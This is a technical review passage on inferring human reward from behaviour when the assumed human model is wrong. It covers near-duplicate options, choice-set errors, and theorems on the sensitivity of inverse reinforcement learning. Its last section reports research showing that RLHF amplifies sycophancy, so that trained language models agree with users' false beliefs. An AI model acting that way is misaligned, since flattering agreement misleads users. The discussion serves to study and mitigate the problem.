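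An item and its near-copy can split the weight unevenly. In their own illustration on a square, an answer in one corner has a weight of 0.375, but after they add a near-copy, the original has 0.025 and the copy 0.395. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) develops weights that are similar for nearby items and work with any measure of distance. The simplest version links items that are closer than a given threshold, gives an equal share to each group of items with the same neighbours, and averages the resulting weights over the thresholds. Someone still has to choose the measure of distance, as Halpern and colleagues also note about the earlier weights, and LESS has the same problem with features.

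*Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (Ahmmed and Tuhin, 2026) tests a correction of the same form as LESS on language models that choose from a list of options, for instance to decide what a customer's message is about. With five paraphrases of one wrong option on the list, a small model's accuracy fell from 96% to 57%. Dividing each option's exponentiated score by its summed similarity to the others raised accuracy to 74% without retraining. In another model, where the options influence each other before the model scores them, the duplicates cut accuracy from 88% to 56%, and the same correction didn't help. Rescaling all the scores, which amounts to changing β, can't help in either case because it doesn't change which option ranks first.

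### When the robot is wrong about the options

LESS assumes that the robot knows which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines cases where the robot may not know. Its opening example is a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because the flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that thinks she also considered a cheaper, larger packet concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

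If the person picks something that isn't on the robot's list, the robot can detect that the list is wrong and fall back on safe behaviour. Freedman and colleagues studied cases where the person's choice doesn't reveal the error. They sorted these cases into classes by how the person's and robot's lists overlap and by whether the best option across both lists was available to the person. They simulated each class in four grid worlds with patches of lava, where the person always gave the best demonstration on her own list. Regret is the reward lost compared with a robot that had the right list, so negative regret means the error helped.

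| Class | The robot's list, compared with the person's | Could the person pick the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves some out | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds some | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Leaves some out and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds some | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Leaves some out and adds others | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors did no harm. The high average for B3 comes from a few cases with very large regret, the worst being 24.7. In one B3 case, the person had only two routes, both long and full of lava, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list of her options left out the other route and included several that were shorter and had less lava. Her choice was the worst on that list, so the robot concluded that she wanted long routes and lava, when she wanted to avoid both. This can't happen in class B2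 if she had at least two options of different value, because the robot's list also includes the worse option she rejected.

Swapping the two lists in an A1 case gives an A2 case with the opposite regret. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average regret is zero whenever the person would choose the same thing from either list and each pair of lists is as likely as its reverse. An error can help by making the robot more confident in the truth than the evidence warrants.

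They suggest giving the robot a list that is too long rather than too short, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. The average benefit in A2 is very small compared with its standard deviation (0.49 over 24 trials), so the argument rests mostly on avoiding B3. Long lists have drawbacks too. In a separate test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot's list also had one that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. That extra route led to a regret of 0.666. If the robot uses the Boltzmann model, a longer list can also bring in more near-duplicates, which distort the inference even when the person did have all those options. The main experiment used random lists, although people's blind spots aren't random.

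## How wrong can the human model be before the inferred reward is wrong?

Each failure so far came from a specific mistake, such as a wrong β, a missing feature or the wrong list of options. Since no human model is perfect, it matters whether small mistakes of any kind lead to only small errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved two theorems about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, one discouraging and one encouraging.

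### Measuring the two errors

The true policy, π\*, gives the probability of each action for a person with reward parameters θ. The robot doesn't know π\*, so it uses an assumed policy, π̃, which is usually the Boltzmann model. Instead of computing a posterior, it picks the single θ that makes the observed actions most probable under π̃. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood, and it copes better with large problems:

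θ̃ = the θ that maximizes (1/n) Σ log π̃(a_t | s_t; θ)

Here a_t is the person's action in state s_t, and n is the number of observations. The reward error is ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖², the squared distance between the inferred parameters θ̃ and the true parameters θ\*.

For the error in the human model, Hong and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts choices that follow another:

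KL(π\* ‖ π̃) = Σ π\*(a) · log[ π\*(a) / π̃(a) ]

The divergence is zero when the model matches the person's behavior. If a person goes left 73% of the time and the model predicts 50%, the divergence is 0.11. If the model predicts 99%, the divergence is 0.67, because the model assigns only a 1% chance to going right, which the person does 27% of the time. The worst-case version takes the largest divergence over all states and all values of θ. The average version uses only the true θ and weights each state by how often the person visits it.

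### A tiny error in exactly the wrong place

The discouraging theorem applies when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any dataset, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as you like, even where the two differ most, but whose true reward parameters are far from the inferred ones.

Constructing this person starts with choosing a θ\* far from the θ̃ that the robot infers from the data. The person behaves exactly as the robot's model predicts, except that under θ\* their policy has narrow spikes of extra probability at exactly the actions in the dataset. These spikes make θ\* the best explanation of the data under the true policy, but the robot's model doesn't include them.

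The spikes can be high while adding little divergence because they are narrow. Suppose actions run from 0 to 1, and the model spreads probability evenly over them under θ\*. A spike 100 times as high as its surroundings but only a millionth wide holds 0.01% of the probability and produces a divergence of about 0.0004. A narrower spike of the same height produces even less divergence.

The construction guarantees a squared error of about a quarter of the largest squared distance between any two parameter settings, which is still very bad. The theorem's claim that the error can exceed half that squared distance is slightly too strong. If θ runs from 0 to 1 and the robot infers 0.5, the squared error can't be more than 0.25.

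Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, since the person's bias has to fall on exactly the actions in the dataset and on none of the actions right beside them. Almost no dataset from the person in the example would look like the one the robot saw. Each observed action is the person's single most likely one, as the theorem requires, but the person would land in the spike only about once in 10,000 actions.

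### When the error has a limit

The encouraging theorem puts a limit on the expected reward error:

expected ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) · average KL divergence

It requires both policies to be strongly log-concave in θ. This means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, bends downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative −c, for some c above zero. Such a curve has no flat stretches and at most one peak.

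With enough data, the inferred θ̃ is the value of θ with the highest score, where the score is the average log-probability that the assumed model gives to the person's actions. Because of strong log-concavity, the score at the true θ\* is at least (c/2) · ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² below this maximum. The maximum can't exceed the true policy's score, because no model predicts people's actions better on average than their actual probabilities do. The true policy's score exceeds the assumed model's score at θ\* by exactly the KL divergence, so (c/2) · ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² is at most the KL divergence, as the theorem states.

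This argument needs only the assumed model to be log-concave. The proof in the paper's appendix uses both policies and has a gap in its last step, where it drops a term comparing the two policies at θ̃ by treating it as a KL divergence, which can't be negative. The term isn't a KL divergence, and can be negative, because the data come from a person acting on θ\*. The shorter argument still proves the theorem for large samples. With small samples, a robot will also make errors by chance, even if its model is perfect, and the limit doesn't include those errors.

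How close the theorem's limit is to the actual error depends on the range of values θ can take. Suppose a person with a true β of 1 chooses between an option worth θ and one worth nothing. The true θ is 1, so the person takes the first option 73% of the time. A robot that assumes β = 2 infers θ = 0.5, a squared error of 0.25. At the true θ, its model predicts 88%, which gives a divergence of 0.083. If θ can only be between 0 and 1, c is 0.42 and the theorem limits the squared error to 0.39, which is fairly close. If θ can be as high as 5, c is below 0.0002 and the limit is about 900, because at high values of θ the model predicts that the person will take the first option almost every time, so the choices provide very little information about θ.

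A smaller divergence lowers the limit on the error but not necessarily the error itself, so the theorem doesn't quite support Hong and colleagues' conclusion that refining the human model will steadily improve the inferred reward. If the robot in the example switches from β = 2 to β = 0.5, its divergence falls from 0.083 to 0.026, but it infers θ = 2, so its squared error rises from 0.25 to 1. Milli and Dragan found a similar problem with real people.

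### Are people log-concave?

Hong and colleagues give an intuition for why log-concavity might be common. Log-concavity fails if an action becomes less attractive as θ rises and then becomes more attractive again. That would be odd in a simple choice. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, making chocolate better won't make them switch to vanilla.

But it can happen when people plan ahead. In a counterexample on a 3-by-3 grid, a person stands in the centre, and the value of going up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. It falls from 10 at θ = 0 to 5 at θ = 5, then rises back to 10 at θ = 10. Going up is the best move when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. If the other moves keep the same value throughout, a robot that sees the person go up can explain it equally well with θ = 0 or θ = 10, and a slight error in its model could change which one it infers.

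In the talk *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan said that log-concavity "probably is not true of human behavior, but almost". However, the theorem doesn't cover behaviour that is only almost log-concave. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on the theorem's limit when log-concavity fails could get a catastrophically bad reward function without knowing it. Dragan still thought better human models would probably lead to better reward models, and hoped that large AI models' understanding of human behaviour would speed up what had been slow progress.

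Even where the condition holds, the limit can be too loose to use. For a person and a robot that differ only in their discount factors, γ\* and γ̃, Hong and colleagues derive:

average KL ≤ 2 · |A| · R_max · |γ̃ − γ\*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*)]

Here |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. The paper doesn't put numbers into the formula, but its gridworld experiments suggest five actions, a maximum reward of 4, and discount factors of 0.98 and, for a short-sighted person, 0.9. With these values, the formula limits the divergence to 1,600. The squared reward error can't exceed 9 anyway, because θ lies between 1 and 4 in those gridworlds, so the theorem would tighten that limit only if c were above 355. If c were 1, the two discount factors would have to agree to within about 0.00005 for the theorem to tighten it. The formula shows that a smaller gap between the discount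 factors permits less error, but it isn't a usable guarantee.

### Testing it on simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues also measured both errors directly in 8-by-4 gridworlds with lava, a goal worth θ = 3 and a closer waypoint worth 1. Moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. The robot inferred θ, assuming that the person was noisily rational. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping (the illusion of control), so they headed for the goal even when the waypoint was much closer and safer. Others were myopic and preferred the waypoint. In three layouts, the reward error was small when the divergence was small, and it grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased.

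They found the same in Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The robot inferred the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines push sideways, and others had not finished learning the game.

For the last test, ten people from the Berkeley labs played a version with simpler controls, and Hong and colleagues trained a single policy to imitate them all. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The robot's model of the human started as a near-optimal player, and the researchers mixed in increasing amounts of the imitation policy. The reward error shrank as the model got closer to the imitation policy.

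These results make ordinary biases seem less likely to cause sudden catastrophes, but the tests were easy in two ways. The robot inferred only one number in each test, so it could never confuse one feature of the reward with another. The human test also improved the human model by mixing in the right answer, whereas real improvements may fix one bias while leaving others, or make the model better in some states and worse in others.

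### The case against the encouraging theorem

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, raise three objections. First, the distance between parameters can be misleading. In the example with two options, robots that infer θ = 0.5 and θ = 2 both identify the option the person prefers, while 0.01 and −0.01 are much closer together but imply opposite preferences. (The size of θ does matter when the robot has to weigh it against something of known value, like the waypoint.) Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, when there are usually many, and leave log-concavity mostly unexamined.

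Skalse and Abate instead remove any differences between the two reward functions that never affect how policies rank, scale the functions to the same size and measure the distance that is left. The distance is 0 if the functions rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

With this measure, they proved that the standard models have no robustness to a wrong discount factor, however small the error. Suppose a person can go from A to C directly or through B. Now add 900 to the reward for going from A to B, and subtract 1,000 from the reward for going from B to C. For a person with a discount factor of 0.9, the detour is worth the same as before, because the loss comes one step later and counts as 900. They therefore behave the same way under both reward functions, and the robot infers the same reward function in either case. But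 if the robot assumes a discount factor of 0.89, the loss counts as only 890, and the second reward function makes the detour 10 points more attractive, so the robot must be wrong in at least one case. Larger changes to the rewards would make the difference as big as you like, even if the discount factors were much closer together.

They proved the same for transition probabilities. On a slippery grid, for example, a person who steps right might move straight right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each of these moves has the same average as −1 for straight right and 2 for each diagonal. If moves to the left earn the opposite rewards, a person on the slippery grid behaves the same way under both reward functions. On a grid without slipping, the first favours going right and the second favours going left.

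A wrong β, however, causes no error by this measure, because it only rescales the inferred reward function and the measure ignores scale. This assumes that the robot knows exactly how often the person takes each action. If the robot has seen the person choose tea only once and its β is too high, it can be almost certain of the wrong preference.

### Why both sets of theorems can be true

Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, including those with huge rewards that cancel out, and they count a model as not robust if it fails for even one pair of reward functions. In Hong and colleagues' gridworlds, the reward functions differ only in the value of the goal, so nothing can cancel out.

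Strong log-concavity also excludes the cancelling cases. If the reward can change without changing what the assumed person does, the log-probability is flat in that direction, and no c above zero satisfies the condition. The encouraging theorem therefore can't apply to the Boltzmann model when every reward function is allowed, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Skalse and Abate agree that a smaller set of reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, but the set then has to include the true one. The example of the robot arm with no feature for distance from people showed that this is hard to ensure. A larger set is more likely to include the true reward function, but it also includes more reward functions that the robot can't tell apart.

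*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, under the standard models, having several best-fitting reward functions is harmless if the robot stays in the environment where it learned. It becomes a problem when the robot moves to a new environment, which is where an inferred reward is most useful.

### Learners, imperfect experts and biased raters

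One way to tell reward functions apart is to watch someone do the same task in several environments. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the robot choose which environment to ask for next. In a test with 100 random mazes, a version that chose actively from the start did as well after 20 demonstrations as a robot that took the mazes in turn did after 100. They judge an inferred reward function by how well the robot performs when it acts on it, which avoids the problem with parameter distance. If the expert doesn't fit the assumed model, for instance because the robot has the wrong β, their guarantees still hold with an extra error proportional to how suboptimal the expert is. This result resembles Hong and colleagues' limit, but it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the simulated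 experts in the main experiments fitted the model exactly.

People who are still learning a task are another common source of misspecification. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies two kinds of learner. The first kind only has to shrink its average loss per step, compared with always choosing the best action. A robot can find this learner's favourite action by assuming it is the learner's most recent action, but it can't work out what the other actions are worth. If a learner always picks the first action, the others may be worthless or just as good, and the robot can't find out which by collecting more data.

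The second kind of learner gradually becomes Boltzmann-rational, so it keeps choosing worse options at rates that depend on their value. The robot can then estimate the whole reward function from how often the learner takes each action, and the estimate's average error shrinks over time. As in Chan and colleagues' work, mistakes are informative if the robot knows the rule that produces them. The guarantee is weak when the learner rarely takes some actions, and it requires the robot to know β.

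Optimizing a language model for an inferred reward can amplify errors in that reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces how a bias in human ratings leads models to agree with users' false beliefs. If raters favour agreement, a reward model trained with Bradley–Terry can learn to favour it too. In the idealized case, training then makes each answer's probability proportional to its original probability times exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly developers optimize. If a model initially agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and agreeing answers score one point more than corrections, agreement rises to 54% when β is 1 and to 90% when β is 3.

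Agreement can increase even when the reward model favours corrections on average, because under strong optimization a few agreeing answers with very high scores can outweigh the rest. Shapira and colleagues therefore derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps it from rising above its original level. In their experiments, the reward model often favoured agreement, and this changed the trained model's behaviour in every setup they tried.
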